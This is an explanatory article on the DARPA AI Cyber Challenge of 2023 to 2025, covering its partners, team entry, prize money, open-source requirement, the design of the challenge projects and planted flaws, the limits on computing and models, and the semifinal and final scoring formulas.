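# The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025: design, rules and scoring

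## Who ran the competition, how teams entered and what it paid

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a two-year prize competition for software that, without human involvement, finds and repairs security flaws in open-source code, which anyone may read, use and change. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US defence department, announced it in August 2023, held a semifinal in August 2024 and named the winners in August 2025. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a similar agency for medicine, joined in March 2024.

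Teams spent months building their systems, and "no human involved" applied only to running them. Under the *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), DARPA cut off each team's access to the cloud account where its system ran when a round of the final opened. The system then had to accept tasks, look for flaws, write repairs and submit its answers by itself.

An invented example shows what that work involves. Suppose a picture viewer written in the C programming language can display a caption stored in the picture file. The first byte of the caption gives its length, and the programmer has set aside 16 bytes of memory for the text, but the viewer doesn't check that the caption fits. If a file gives the length as 200, the viewer copies 200 bytes into the 16-byte space, and the extra 184 overwrite whatever lies next in memory. This is a buffer overflow, a common kind of vulnerability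 (a flaw that an attacker can exploit). An attacker who sends out a doctored picture can crash the viewer and may be able to make it run their own code.

Developers usually automate the search for such a flaw by fuzzing, which means running the program on huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it crash. A viewer with windows and menus is awkward to run millions of times, so a developer writes a harness, a small program that passes a block of bytes straight to the caption-reading code. An overflow can also go unnoticed, because C does not stop a program that overruns its memory, so the developer builds the viewer with a sanitizer, extra code that halts the program and reports the error at the first bad write. With the sanitizer, a file with a length byte of 200 followed by 200 letters crashes the viewer every time.

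In AIxCC, an input like that counted as a proof of vulnerability (PoV) when fed through a harness. A patch is a change to the source code that removes the flaw, in this case a line that rejects any caption longer than 16 bytes. Deleting the caption feature would also stop the crash, so DARPA also tested the patched program's normal functions. DARPA calls a system that does all of this automatically a cyber reasoning system (CRS).

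### The launch and the partners

DARPA announced the contest on 9 August 2023 at Black Hat USA, a security conference in Las Vegas. DARPA (2023) argued that critical infrastructure is especially vulnerable to attack because nobody has tools that can secure software at the necessary scale. DARPA focused on open-source code because most software is open source and volunteers often maintain it. The announcement cites a Linux Foundation estimate that roughly 80% of modern software stacks include open-source components, in everything from phones to electrical grids.

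DARPA had staged a contest between automatic systems before, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) call AIxCC its spiritual successor in *SoK*, a long study of the AIxCC final. Several of these researchers work at Georgia Tech or Smart Information Flow Technologies, which both had people on finalist teams, though they also had the organisers' database to work from. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, systems attacked their opponents' programs while defending their own. The programs were customised for the contest, supplied as compiled machine code, and ran on an operating system called DECREE. AIxCC's systems did not attack each other. They worked on the source code of real programs in C and Java, so a flaw they found could matter to people outside the contest, and the maintainers could in principle adopt the repair. The other large difference was that AIxCC's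 systems had access to large language models, which did not exist in usable form in 2016.

Those models came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which were partners in the competition from the first day. For the semifinal, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI provided each team with $5,000 in model credits, and Microsoft added credits for Azure, its cloud service. For the final, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits, or $50,000 per team, so each finalist had $150,000 in credits to develop its system. Microsoft also gave expert advice to both organisers and teams.

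The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a project of the Linux Foundation, advised on the test tasks. DARPA wanted these to resemble flaws people had already found in real open-source programs, and it planned to design them with OpenSSF. It also said in December 2023 that the AI companies would design some of the tasks. The companies were not allowed to enter the competition, which avoided an obvious conflict of interest.

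ARPA-H joined the competition on 21 March 2024, seven months after the launch, when ransomware attacks on American health care were much in the news. According to DARPA (2024), ARPA-H contributed $20 million to reward top teams and help move the technology into medical devices, hospital IT and biotech equipment. ARPA-H also supplied expertise in health-care software, and the final's test programs included several used in medicine.

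### Who could enter

Teams could enter by two routes. In the Open Track, the default, a team registered on the website and submitted a five-page paper describing its technical plan. DARPA did not score these papers, but it could reject a team whose paper did not meet the guidelines. Through the Small Business Track, DARPA paid up to seven companies $1 million each based on a written concept, before any of their systems had been tested.

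DARPA first planned to pay those companies through an existing federal programme that contracts research to small firms. It extended the deadline for proposals in September 2023 and reopened the call in October. In December it dropped the plan and offered prizes instead, as DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes* (2023) explains. Each applicant wrote a one-page abstract and a paper of up to 20 pages. Version 5 of DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) gives the weights: 35% for the system's feasibility, 35% for the technical approach, and 10% each for the abstract, the open-source strategy and the overall quality of the proposal. Government experts, including people from the Air Force Research Lab and ARPA-H, judged the papers. Companies that lost went into the Open Track automatically, and from then on DARPA ranked all teams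 by the same method.

Each team's official contact had to be a US citizen or permanent resident, but the other members could come from anywhere. Team Atlanta, which won the competition, had members from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities. Theori's members were in the United States and South Korea.

DARPA was stricter about conflicts of interest:

- No government body, American or foreign, could enter, sponsor a team or lend it an official affiliation. Government employees could take part only in their own time and on work unrelated to their duties.
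- DARPA's own staff and support contractors could not enter, nor could their spouses, dependents or anyone else in their households.
- The same bar covered contest judges, anyone whom DARPA paid to support the contest, and collaborators with a formal research agreement, including their employees at work.
- Teams could not share members, sponsors or technical approaches with one another.

### From registration to the final

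At launch, DARPA planned three rounds. A qualifying event would pick up to 20 teams for the semifinal, and up to five of those would win money and go on to the final. In December 2023, DARPA merged the qualifier into the semifinal and raised the number of finalists to seven. It said it wanted to let more teams take part and give them time to build their systems. As a result, every team that submitted an acceptable system got a scored run in August 2024.

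Registration opened on 13 December 2023, and the small-business competition closed a month later. DARPA named that competition's winners on 11 March 2024, published the semifinal documents on 29 March and closed the Open Track on 30 April. Teams could try their systems on sample tasks from the end of May and had to submit the finished version by 15 July. DARPA announced the semifinal results at DEF CON, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas, which ran from 8 to 11 August.

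Zhang and colleagues count 42 teams at this stage, while DARPA (2024) reported receiving "nearly 40" systems, perhaps because a few registered teams never delivered one. To win a semifinal prize, a team had to place in the top seven, score above zero, beat a baseline of publicly available tools and submit a technical report. Seven teams qualified: Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Theori, Shellphish, Lacrosse, 42-b3yond-6ug and all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain.

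Before the final's single scored round, DARPA scheduled three unscored practice rounds, opening on 1 April, 6 May and 5 June 2025, and all seven teams had to take part. The scored round was scheduled to open on 26 June and ran for about 143 hours. It had been over for weeks when the results were presented at DEF CON in August. DARPA announced the winners on 8 August. Team Atlanta came first, Trail of Bits second and Theori third.

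### The prize money

The prize fund totaled $29.5 million. It included seven small-business prizes of $1 million each and seven semifinal prizes of $2 million each. The final paid $4 million for first place, $3 million for second and $1.5 million for third.

| Team | Small-business prize | Semifinal | Final | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | – | $2M | $4M | $6M |
| Trail of Bits | $1M | $2M | $3M | $6M |
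| Theori | – | $2M | $1.5M | $3.5M |
| Shellphish | $1M | $2M | – | $3M |
| Lacrosse | $1M | $2M | – | $3M |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $1M | $2M | – | $3M |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | – | $2M | – | $2M |
| Zellic, VERSATIL and PANACEA | $1M each | – | – | $3M |
| **All teams** | **$7M** | **$14M** | **$8.5M** | **$29.5M** |

DARPA (2024) listed the seven small-business winners in March of that year, and four of them reached the final. The $1 million small-business prize brought Trail of Bits' total winnings level with those of the team that won the final. The semifinal paid out nearly half of all the prize money in equal shares, so for most teams the largest increase in prize money came from placing seventh rather than eighth. Prizes in the final depended only on rank, regardless of the margin, and the four teams below third place got nothing more.

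Reports from 2023 give a smaller figure. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF to Support DARPA on New AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2023) put the prizes at $18.5 million, the sum of five semifinal prizes of $2 million each and $8.5 million for the final. Magzter's *Biden Administration kicks off 'AI Cyber Challenge' to boost open source software* (2023) reported that the $7 million for small businesses was separate at that point. Of the $11 million difference, $4 million came from two extra semifinal prizes and $7 million was the small-business money, which DARPA later counted as prizes.

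ARPA-H's $20 million did not increase the published prizes. The announcement described it as expanding the prize pool, but the Rules that DARPA issued eight days later still gave the total as $29.5 million, as did DARPA's statement after the semifinal. The money may have paid for some of the prizes already promised, or for the later work of putting the systems to use.

When DARPA and ARPA-H announced the winners, they offered a further $1.4 million to competing teams that integrate their technology into real software relevant to critical infrastructure. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* mentions hospital systems as one example. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, said the money would go to participants who can show that their technology is deployed. If DARPA and ARPA-H pay all of it, the total comes to $30.9 million.

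### The open-source condition

Semifinal and final prizes made up most of this money. To accept one, or to compete in the final, a team had to agree to publish both its semifinal and final systems within two weeks after the final, under an open-source licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. If a team missed the deadline, DARPA could publish the systems itself, and a team that refused to comply faced disqualification.

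The condition did not cover the $1 million small-business prizes, so Zellic, VERSATIL and PANACEA, which won those and advanced no further, could keep their code private. It also exempted intellectual property that a team had owned before the contest began in March 2024 and outside commercial products that its system relied on. Because of the exemption for commercial products, anyone can read and change a published system, but running it as its makers did may require paying for access to a company's language model.

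DARPA updated the open-source requirement in October and December 2023, according to the change log in version 5 of the Rules, dated 29 March 2024. The log lists the open-source section again among the March changes but doesn't give the earlier wording. DARPA probably issued a later version of the Rules, because its 2025 guide referred teams to them for the authoritative dates of that year's rounds, and version 5 gives only August 2025 as the date of the final.

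The guide required every team to put a licence file at the top level of its code repository. In June 2025, three weeks before the scored round was due to open, DARPA added a section on licences for custom models, meaning AI models that teams had trained themselves. Teams had to publish the architecture and weights (the numbers that training produces) of these models. They could keep the training data private if the organisers had access to it and could reproduce the model.

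Four of the seven systems were public on the day DARPA named the winners. According to ARPA-H's slightly later account, five were. DARPA promised the rest "in the coming weeks", although its Rules specified two weeks. By 2026, Zhang and colleagues had access to the code for all seven. OpenSSF now hosts two projects from the contest, OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain, and has set up a group to continue work on cyber reasoning systems.

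## How the test programs were built and the limits on the systems

Each test task in AIxCC, called a challenge project, was a version of a real open-source program. It came with source code, tools for building the program and a deadline, and nearly always with one or more harnesses. The organisers usually planted vulnerabilities in the program, but a system could also score with a zero-day, a flaw already in the real program that its maintainers didn't know about. Teams never knew in advance how many flaws a project contained.

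### The semifinal projects

Programmers usually store code in a repository, which keeps a history of every change, or commit. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024), the semifinal organisers replaced each program's real history with one large commit containing the whole program, followed by commits that they had written themselves or adapted from old ones. Some of these later commits introduced a flaw and others were harmless. The systems only had to examine the later commits, which numbered fewer than 100 per project according to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup*.

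Each planted flaw came from a single commit, and no commit introduced more than one flaw. A system had to name the commit that introduced the flaw as well as submit a PoV, so each flaw had only one correct commit to name.

DARPA allowed for up to seven projects and used five. The AIxCC results page lists the Linux kernel, Jenkins (which automates building and testing software), the web server Nginx, the database SQLite3, and Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents. DARPA had told teams beforehand that Linux and Jenkins would appear, and encouraged them to practise on sample tasks made from both. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2025), Andrew Carney, DARPA's programme manager for the contest, counted 59 planted flaws across the five projects. DARPA had said it would base fewer than a third of the flaws on existing vulnerabilities, so at least 40 should have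 been new.

Because the organisers planted flaws in public software, a team could look for them by comparing the test version with the public one, since any differences were probably the organisers' work. DARPA at first banned such comparisons. It dropped the ban in spring 2024 because comparing versions of a program is a normal way to analyse it. By then, DARPA was also making so many other changes to the code that comparisons were likely to be less useful for finding the planted flaws.

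### The final projects

Adapting each program for the semifinal took a lot of engineering. For the final, the organisers built on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source programs. Programs on OSS-Fuzz already have harnesses and build instructions that the organisers could reuse. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers listed programs that matter to infrastructure and health care, then worked with the OSS-Fuzz team to add important ones that the service did not yet cover.

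The final had two types of task. In a full-scan, the system had 12 hours to search a whole code base, as a maintainer might before releasing a new version. In a delta-scan, it had six hours to find flaws that one proposed change to a code base introduced or exposed. DARPA gives the example of a change that alters a setting and so switches on existing code that contains a flaw. The semifinal tasks were closer to delta-scans, since the systems could ignore everything in the first commit.

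There were 53 challenge projects. Five had no harness, the ready-made way for a system to feed input into the program, and DARPA treated these as unscored research. The other 48 came from 24 repositories, some of which supplied several projects. Wireshark, a network traffic analyser, supplied seven. The breakdown below follows the task lists that Zhang and colleagues published.

| | Full-scan | Delta-scan | Total |
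|---|---|---|---|
| Scored projects in C | 9 | 23 | 32 |
| Scored projects in Java | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Planted flaws in C | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Planted flaws in Java | 13 | 10 | 23 |
| Scored projects with no planted flaw | 7 | 5 | 12 |

The last row conflicts with the paper's text, which says that eight scored projects had no planted flaw, but the paper's lists show twelve. The total of 63 planted flaws is also lower than the 70 that Carney gave in August 2025, perhaps because he included the unscored projects.

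More than half of the planted flaws were in four programs: Wireshark, curl, and the Java libraries PDFBox and POI, which handle PDF and Microsoft Office files. The three programs that Zhang and colleagues class as health-care software had none, so a system could score in them only by finding a zero-day.

The programs also varied greatly in size. The image library libexif has about 16,000 lines of code, and Wireshark has 4.9 million. Building Wireshark produced 47 harnesses of roughly 455 megabytes each, enough to exhaust the disk space or memory of some systems. A few projects did not follow the usual OSS-Fuzz set-up. PDFBox, for example, downloaded its own copy of the Java fuzzing tool instead of using the one the systems had installed. Projects outside the competition have similar quirks, so these obstacles made the test more realistic, though handling them has little to do with understanding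 vulnerabilities.

In the delta-scans, the size of a change indicated whether it had a planted flaw. Changes with one ran from 163 to 1,407 lines, while those without one ran from about 3,200 lines to more than a million. A team that had noticed the pattern could have set its system to spend less time on the long changes.

During the round, the organisers also sent the systems 13 vulnerability reports, eight true and five false, and asked them to judge each one. These reports, called SARIF broadcasts, used the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format, a standard format for the output of tools that inspect code without running it. Developers receive many such warnings and have to work out which are real. One false report for a curl task pointed to the code that handles web traffic, but the planted flaw was in the code for a different protocol. The organisers call the report "wildly incorrect"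 in AIxCC's *Very Normal, Everything Is Fine V3*.

### Why the organisers wrote their own flaws

The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand. Putting old flaws back would have been the easiest way to get realistic ones, but language models learn from public code, security advisories and published repairs, so a model might have remembered an old flaw and its fix. The organisers often modelled their own flaws on historical ones. For instance, AIxCC's *cold double* describes a Wireshark task with six planted flaws. In one, the program keeps using a block of memory after releasing it, a mistake that Wireshark's developers had made before in other places.

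A few of the flaws were real ones that the organisers came across while preparing the tasks or that OSS-Fuzz had found but nobody had reported. AIxCC's *Arch Assembly Full* mentions one in POI, which the organisers put in a full-scan because it was already part of the code. They also chose a full-scan for two planted backdoors, so that these would blend into a large code base.

The task based on Log4j, a Java logging library, looks like an exception to the policy on old flaws. Its code dates from July 2013, and its flaw is of the same type as Log4Shell, one of the most famous vulnerabilities since its disclosure in 2021. The training data of any recent language model would include descriptions of Log4Shell.

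The organisers deliberately made some flaws easy to find. According to Zhang and colleagues, most of those in Wireshark, systemd (which manages services on Linux) and the network proxy shadowsocks-libev were meant to test patching and the sorting of duplicates. The shadowsocks task, for example, repeats the same mistake at five places in one large function, and the resulting crashes differ only in their line numbers. A system that sorts crashes by function will treat the five flaws as one and miss four.

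The organisers designed the Wireshark flaw in AIxCC's *brown eyebrow* to be fairly easy to identify but hard to trigger with a proof of vulnerability (PoV).

### An example from curl

Curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. The organisers chose it because so much other software depends on it, probably including systems for electronic health records. *AIxCC curl details*, by curl's founder and maintainer Daniel Stenberg (2025), examines how the organisers inserted flaws into its code.

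For one flaw, the organisers added code to curl that reads X-Powered-By, an optional header that a web server sends before the page to name the software behind the site. The code copies the header's value into a 64-byte space, but it bases the length of the copy on the incoming text rather than the size of the space, so a value longer than 64 characters overwrites neighbouring memory. The bug is much like the caption bug in the picture viewer. A PoV needs only a server reply with an overlong X-Powered-By line, fed through curl's HTTP harness.

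The organisers' notes, AIxCC's *Very Normal, Everything Is Fine V4 + XHTTPwned*, describe this curl overflow as easy to trigger and a common kind of mistake. They suggest always copying exactly 64 bytes, which would stop the overflow but make curl read past the end of any shorter value. A sound patch would copy the whole value or 64 bytes, whichever is shorter.

Three other planted flaws are in network protocols that the organisers made up, one of them called "totallyfineprotocl". All three end in the same kind of crash, when curl tries to use memory at an invalid address. Stenberg found them nearly identical. The organisers had in fact written them as a series, in which the crash stays the same but becomes harder to reach:

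- In the first, described in AIxCC's *Very Normal, Everything Is Fine V2*, the system must supply four fixed server replies.
- In the second, curl scrambles a message in several steps and expects the server to send back the result of each. A real server could copy what curl sends, but the system has to prepare the whole exchange beforehand, so it must calculate every step itself.
- The organisers rated the third "maniac difficulty". The system must encrypt a message with AES, a standard cipher, and send the result in a particular text format.

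No team managed to trigger the second or third flaw.

Another task combined an easy flaw with one that depends on leap seconds, the extra seconds that timekeepers occasionally add to the clock. The planted code looks up the current second in a list numbered 0 to 59. It also changes a time setting so that a leap second counts as 60, which is past the end of the list. To trigger the crash, a system had to write a complete file-transfer exchange containing a date that falls on a leap second, such as the one at the end of 2016. The organisers explain in AIxCC's *Dictionaries and leap seconds* that they meant this to be difficult.

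The contest's website listed no vulnerabilities for the last curl task, which puzzled Stenberg. AIxCC's *Towering Attitude* explains that the task was the real change from curl 8.13.0 to 8.14.0, more than 51,000 lines long, and that the systems were looking for zero-days.

Stenberg judged the curl flaws "all rather straight forward" and wrote that future competitions need to "up their game". He suspected that many modern tools could find these flaws, though he had not looked much at the other projects. His criticism is fair about spotting the flaws in the source code, but he did not discuss triggering them, which was sometimes much harder.

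The flaws' realism is more doubtful. The organisers based the made-up protocols on capture-the-flag contests, in which hackers solve artificial security puzzles. Zhang and colleagues point to three flaws in the final, one of them in curl, that are backdoors labelled with the word "flag". A system could repair these by deleting them. The X-Powered-By flaw is closer to a mistake a developer might make. Stenberg had heard that the general idea was to bring back old flaws and did not know why the organisers hadn't done so for curl. They probably avoided old flaws because language models might have recognised them.

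### Time, computing and models

The systems had much tighter limits in the semifinal than in the final. Trail of Bits confirms that semifinal systems had limits of four hours and $100 of model use per project.

| | Semifinal | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Time per project | 4 hours | 6 hours (delta-scan) or 12 hours (full-scan) |
| Computing | Three machines per team, each with 64 virtual cores and 256 GB of memory | $85,000 per team on Microsoft's Azure cloud |
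| Language models | $100 per project | $50,000 per team for the round |
| Internet | None | Restricted |
| Custom models | Banned | Allowed if approved and reproducible |

For the semifinal, teams packaged their systems and the organisers ran them on near-identical hardware. Every request to a language model went through a shared proxy, which forwarded it to one of an approved set of models. DARPA banned custom models because it wanted to see what its partners' general-purpose models could do when every team had the same resources.

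In the final, each team designed its own Azure cluster and paid for it from its Azure budget. A team could, for example, rent powerful machines for fuzzing or add more machines when several tasks arrived at once. The separate $50,000 budget for models came to about $940 per project, more than nine times the semifinal allowance. If a team exceeded either budget, its later submissions did not count. DARPA calculated spending on models from usage records that the systems had to send during the round.

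The systems could reach the competition's own servers, approved language models and whatever they needed to build and run the test programs. Teams could not use outside computers or private online services without permission. They had to get any custom model approved at least seven days before a round and run it on Azure.

Zhang and colleagues found that only two teams adapted open-source language models, and only one used them in the final. They suggest that training a model was expensive and uncertain, while writing good instructions for a commercial model was safer. Team Atlanta used an adapted version of Meta's Llama to gather relevant code when writing patches.

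### Practice rounds and forbidden shortcuts

The organisers tested their own equipment from January to March 2025, then held the three unscored exhibition rounds with the teams. The first round had only two delta-scans, with 48 hours for each. Trail of Bits expected the second to have between 15 and 30 tasks, with up to four running at once, 8 hours for a delta-scan and 24 for a full-scan. Each team could spend $20,000 on computing and $10,000 on models in each of these two rounds.

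After each round, the organisers sent teams the records their systems had transmitted, but could keep the teams' Azure accounts locked for up to a week. DARPA imposed the delay so that teams would build systems that reported properly on their own work. According to Zhang and colleagues, the practice rounds exposed problems for both the organisers and the teams, and prevented failures in the scored round.

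DARPA also banned two shortcuts that could have earned points without real analysis. Teams could not train a model to serve as a lookup table that matches known programs to known vulnerabilities. They also could not look for the planted flaws by searching for the organisers' coding style or by comparing a test program with their own copy of the public version. For the final, this second rule restored much of the ban on comparisons that DARPA had dropped before the semifinal. The organisers planned to audit the results, and a team that broke the rule would probably be disqualified.

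An ordinary language model could still have had some of the same advantage. Handwritten flaws prevented a model from recalling the answer, but they could look out of place. A model trained on curl's public code, for example, might have detected that a protocol called "totallyfineprotocl" did not belong there.

### What the teams spent

Carney put total spending in the scored round at $359,000, out of $945,000 available to the seven teams. The spending included $82,000 for 1.9 million requests to language models. The figures for individual teams come from Zhang and colleagues and add up to slightly less. The teams appear in order of final rank.

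| Team | Computing | Share of budget | Models | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $73,900 | 87% | $29,400 | 59% |
| Trail of Bits | $18,500 | 22% | $21,100 | 42% |
| Theori | $20,300 | 24% | $11,500 | 23% |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | $63,200 | 74% | $12,200 | 24% |
| Shellphish | $54,900 | 65% | $2,900 | 6% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $38,700 | 46% | $1,100 | 2% |
| Lacrosse | $7,100 | 8% | $600 | 1% |

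Team Atlanta spent the most on both computing and models. Five of the seven teams used less than a quarter of their model credits. 42-b3yond-6ug used few largely because its system was designed to find flaws by fuzzing, with language models in a supporting role. Other teams spent little partly because their systems broke down. The Trail of Bits and Theori systems stopped working partway through the round, and Lacrosse's crashed after running out of resources on its own machines, with more than 90% of its computing budget unspent.

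## How points were calculated

DARPA scored each team on what its system submitted. Spending within the budget did not affect the score. The semifinal and the final used different formulas, but both gave more points for repairing a flaw than for finding it and deducted points for wrong submissions.

### The semifinal formula

In the semifinal, a system had to submit the PoV, the commit and the name of the sanitizer that would catch the flaw. If all three were correct, the system earned a discovery point and received an identifier for the flaw, which it had to include when submitting a patch. A system that could repair a flaw but not trigger it therefore earned no points for that flaw.

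DARPA gave one point for each flaw discovered and one for each flaw repaired, as long as the patch stopped the crash and broke no features. It then combined the two totals:

Team score = diversity multiplier × accuracy multiplier × [α × log₁₀(1 + D/α) + β × R]

D is the number of discovery points, R the number of repair points, and α and β are constants whose values the guide does not give. Because of the logarithm, each discovery adds less than the one before, while every repair adds the same amount. The draft of these rules, DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Request for Comments (RFC)* (2023), includes an example with a maximum of 50 points. A system that found every flaw and repaired none would score at most 16.6, less than one that found and repaired a quarter of them.

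The diversity multiplier rewarded systems that could handle many types of flaw. DARPA took the types from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses. If F is the number of types that a system found, P the number it patched and T the number in the whole contest, then:

Diversity multiplier = 1 + log₁₀(1 + F) / (2 × log₁₀(1 + T)) + log₁₀(1 + P) / (2 × log₁₀(1 + T))

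The multiplier lies between 1 and 2. In a contest with seven types, a system that found three types and patched one would get 1 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.5. A second flaw of the same type did not raise the multiplier.

The accuracy multiplier started at 1 and fell along an S-shaped curve as the number of wrong submissions increased. Its formula was φ × σ((δ − n)/μ), where n is the number of wrong submissions, σ is the logistic function and the other symbols are constants that DARPA again did not specify. Duplicate PoVs, failed patches and second attempts at patching the same flaw all counted as wrong. Because the formula used the number of errors rather than their share, a system that made many submissions was penalized more than one that submitted fewer with the same error rate.

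### Trail of Bits' objections to the draft

DARPA published the draft in December 2023 and invited comments of up to 400 words. Trail of Bits replied in January 2024 with *Our thoughts on AIxCC’s competition format*, which set out its objections. DARPA issued revised rules that March.

Language models might have memorized old flaws, such as the Linux kernel flaw, disclosed in 2021, that the draft's sample task reintroduced. Trail of Bits therefore asked DARPA to avoid flaws that were public before the models' training ended. DARPA largely met this request by limiting such flaws to under a third of those it planted.

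Trail of Bits also expected that teams would know every test program in advance and tune their systems to them. It wanted DARPA to keep at least 65% of the programs secret. The March revision set no minimum. DARPA had announced Linux and Jenkins, so at most three of the semifinal's five projects (60%) were secret. For the final, DARPA kept all the programs secret until the round began.

Trail of Bits asked DARPA to use broader categories in the rule on naming the right sanitizer. It pointed out that three separate CWE entries could all describe a single memory error, so a system might understand a flaw and still lose the point by choosing a near-synonym. In March, DARPA kept the rule and listed the standard tools on which it would base its sanitizers, but did not say how finely it would divide those tools' reports. In the final, any reliable crash counted, whether or not a sanitizer caused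 it.

DARPA did not adopt Trail of Bits' proposal to score the speed and memory use of patched programs. A patch could therefore fix a flaw, pass every test and still make the program too slow to use. DARPA considered measuring performance for the final, but only for awards that carried no points.

In the March revision, DARPA also made changes that Trail of Bits had not asked for in its post. It dropped a 5% bonus for patches that passed an automatic check of coding style, and it ended partial credit. Under the draft, a patch would have earned half the points if it broke one feature and a fifth if it broke two.

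### The final's formula

In the final, DARPA scored each challenge project separately and added up the results. There was no diversity multiplier.

Project score = accuracy multiplier × (PoVs + patches + SARIF assessments + bundles)

A PoV was worth up to 2 points, a patch up to 6 and a correct judgement of a SARIF broadcast up to 1. DARPA multiplied each of these values by a factor that fell with time:

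Time factor = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)

A submission earned its full value at the start, three quarters of that halfway through, and half at the deadline. Total time was the task's time limit, but for a SARIF assessment the clock started when the organisers sent out the report. If a system submitted several PoVs for the same flaw, only the last one scored, so each new one slightly reduced the points it could earn.

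DARPA wanted the points to reflect a system's value to open-source maintainers and contributors. Zhang and colleagues explain that a patch earned the most because it solves the problem, while a PoV only demonstrates it. SARIF assessments earned the least because judging a report is partly subjective. Speed mattered much less than the type of submission. A patch submitted at the last minute was worth 3 points, more than a PoV submitted immediately.

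### The accuracy multiplier

The final's accuracy multiplier depended on r, the share of a system's submissions for a project that were accurate:

Accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

The table compares it with the multiplier in version 1 of the final's guide, which DARPA replaced before the scored round.

| Accurate share (r) | Multiplier used in the final | Multiplier in version 1 |
|---|---|---|
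| 0.9 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.9375 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.8704 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 0.6836 | 0.4375 |

A system that was wrong half the time lost only about 6% of its points. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a compromise that discouraged spam but still let teams try risky techniques. Errors in one project did not reduce the points earned in others.

Some submissions were neutral, meaning that DARPA left them out of the calculation of r.

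| | Accurate | Inaccurate | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoV | The scoring PoV for each flaw | No reliable crash | Working duplicate, or a crash caused only by a fault in the harness |
| Patch | Chosen to score | Does not apply or build, fixes no known flaw, breaks a rule, or not chosen to score | Applies and builds but fails a functional test |
| SARIF assessment | Last answer, if right | Wrong or replaced answer | – |
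| Bundle | Correct and scoring | Wrong or duplicate | – |

Server errors and wrongly formatted submissions were also neutral. DARPA was lenient about failed functional tests because developers routinely revise patches after automatic tests reject them, and the systems could not always run the tests themselves. Duplicate PoVs carried no accuracy penalty because extra inputs help check patches.

### Which patches scored

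The organisers first applied each patch to the source code, built the program and ran the functional tests. After the deadline, they tested the patch against variant PoVs, which are all the inputs that trigger the same flaw, whether submitted by a team or created by the organisers. The patch had to stop every one of these inputs from crashing the program.

In the picture viewer example, suppose a team's PoV contains a 200-byte caption and its patch rejects captions longer than 100 bytes. The patch stops the team's own PoV, but a rival's PoV with a 50-byte caption still overflows the 16-byte space, so the patch earns no points.

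The organisers compared the crashes and used their own patches to work out which PoVs belonged to the same flaw. Presumably, they attributed a crash to a flaw if their patch for that flaw stopped the crash.

With this method, a system could score for repairing a flaw it had never triggered if a rival or the organisers had a PoV for it. Zhang and colleagues report that the semifinal's stricter rule had held back systems that wrote good patches but struggled to find flaws. But the new test was only as thorough as the set of PoVs. If only one team found a zero-day, the organisers would probably have only that team's inputs for testing patches. If nobody triggered a real flaw, even a correct patch for it counted as inaccurate.

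A patch can fix several flaws at once, so a system's patches might overlap. The organisers chose which ones would score, and the two descriptions of how they did this differ. Suppose a system submits one patch for each of two flaws, plus a broad patch that fixes both:

- DARPA's guide gives priority to specific patches, then to the smallest set that fixes the most flaws, and then to the latest submission. By that order, the two narrow patches would score up to 12 points together.
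- Zhang and colleagues describe a search for the smallest set that fixes everything, with a preference for specific patches when several cover the same flaw. That would leave only the broad patch, for up to 6 points.

In both accounts, a patch earned at most 6 points, no matter how many flaws it fixed. A system that fixed all five shadowsocks flaws with one patch would get 6 points, while five separate patches could earn 30. Narrow patches are usually easier to review, but because these flaws repeat the same mistake, a maintainer would probably prefer a single change.

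DARPA also banned patches that hide a flaw instead of fixing it. A patch could change only C or Java code, depending on the project. It was not allowed to stop the crash by altering the harness or to pass the functional tests by rewriting them. A patch that broke these rules earned nothing and counted as inaccurate.

More drastic tricks could lead to disqualification. DARPA gave the example of fixing a double free, an error in which a program releases the same block of memory twice, by deleting every instruction that releases memory. This would prevent the error, but the program would keep using more memory. DARPA also prohibited patches that added new features, stopped the sanitizer from detecting an error, or moved the faulty code into a separate process. In Java, a patch could not add or change a Security Manager, a component that restricts what a program may do.

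### SARIF assessments and bundles

For each SARIF broadcast, a system answered "correct" or "incorrect" and gave a reason, which did not affect the score. A system could change its answer, but it then lost time and the earlier answer counted as inaccurate.

A bundle linked submissions about the same flaw. DARPA rewarded correct bundles because they save developers the work of matching reports to repairs, and penalized wrong ones because they mislead developers. The values below are from the text of DARPA's guide.

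| Contents of the bundle | If correct | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PoV and patch | Half their combined value (up to 4) | Minus half their combined value (down to −4) |
| PoV and SARIF broadcast | 1 | 0 |
| Patch and SARIF broadcast | 2 | 0 |
| All three | Half the combined value of PoV and patch, plus 3 (up to 7) | Minus half the combined value of PoV and patch (down to −4) |

Zhang and colleagues give a wider range for bundle scores, from −7 to 7, because their formula makes the whole value of a wrong bundle negative. Under the guide's definition, the SARIF part of a wrong bundle is zero, so the loss cannot exceed 4. The two accounts differ only for wrong bundles that included a SARIF broadcast.

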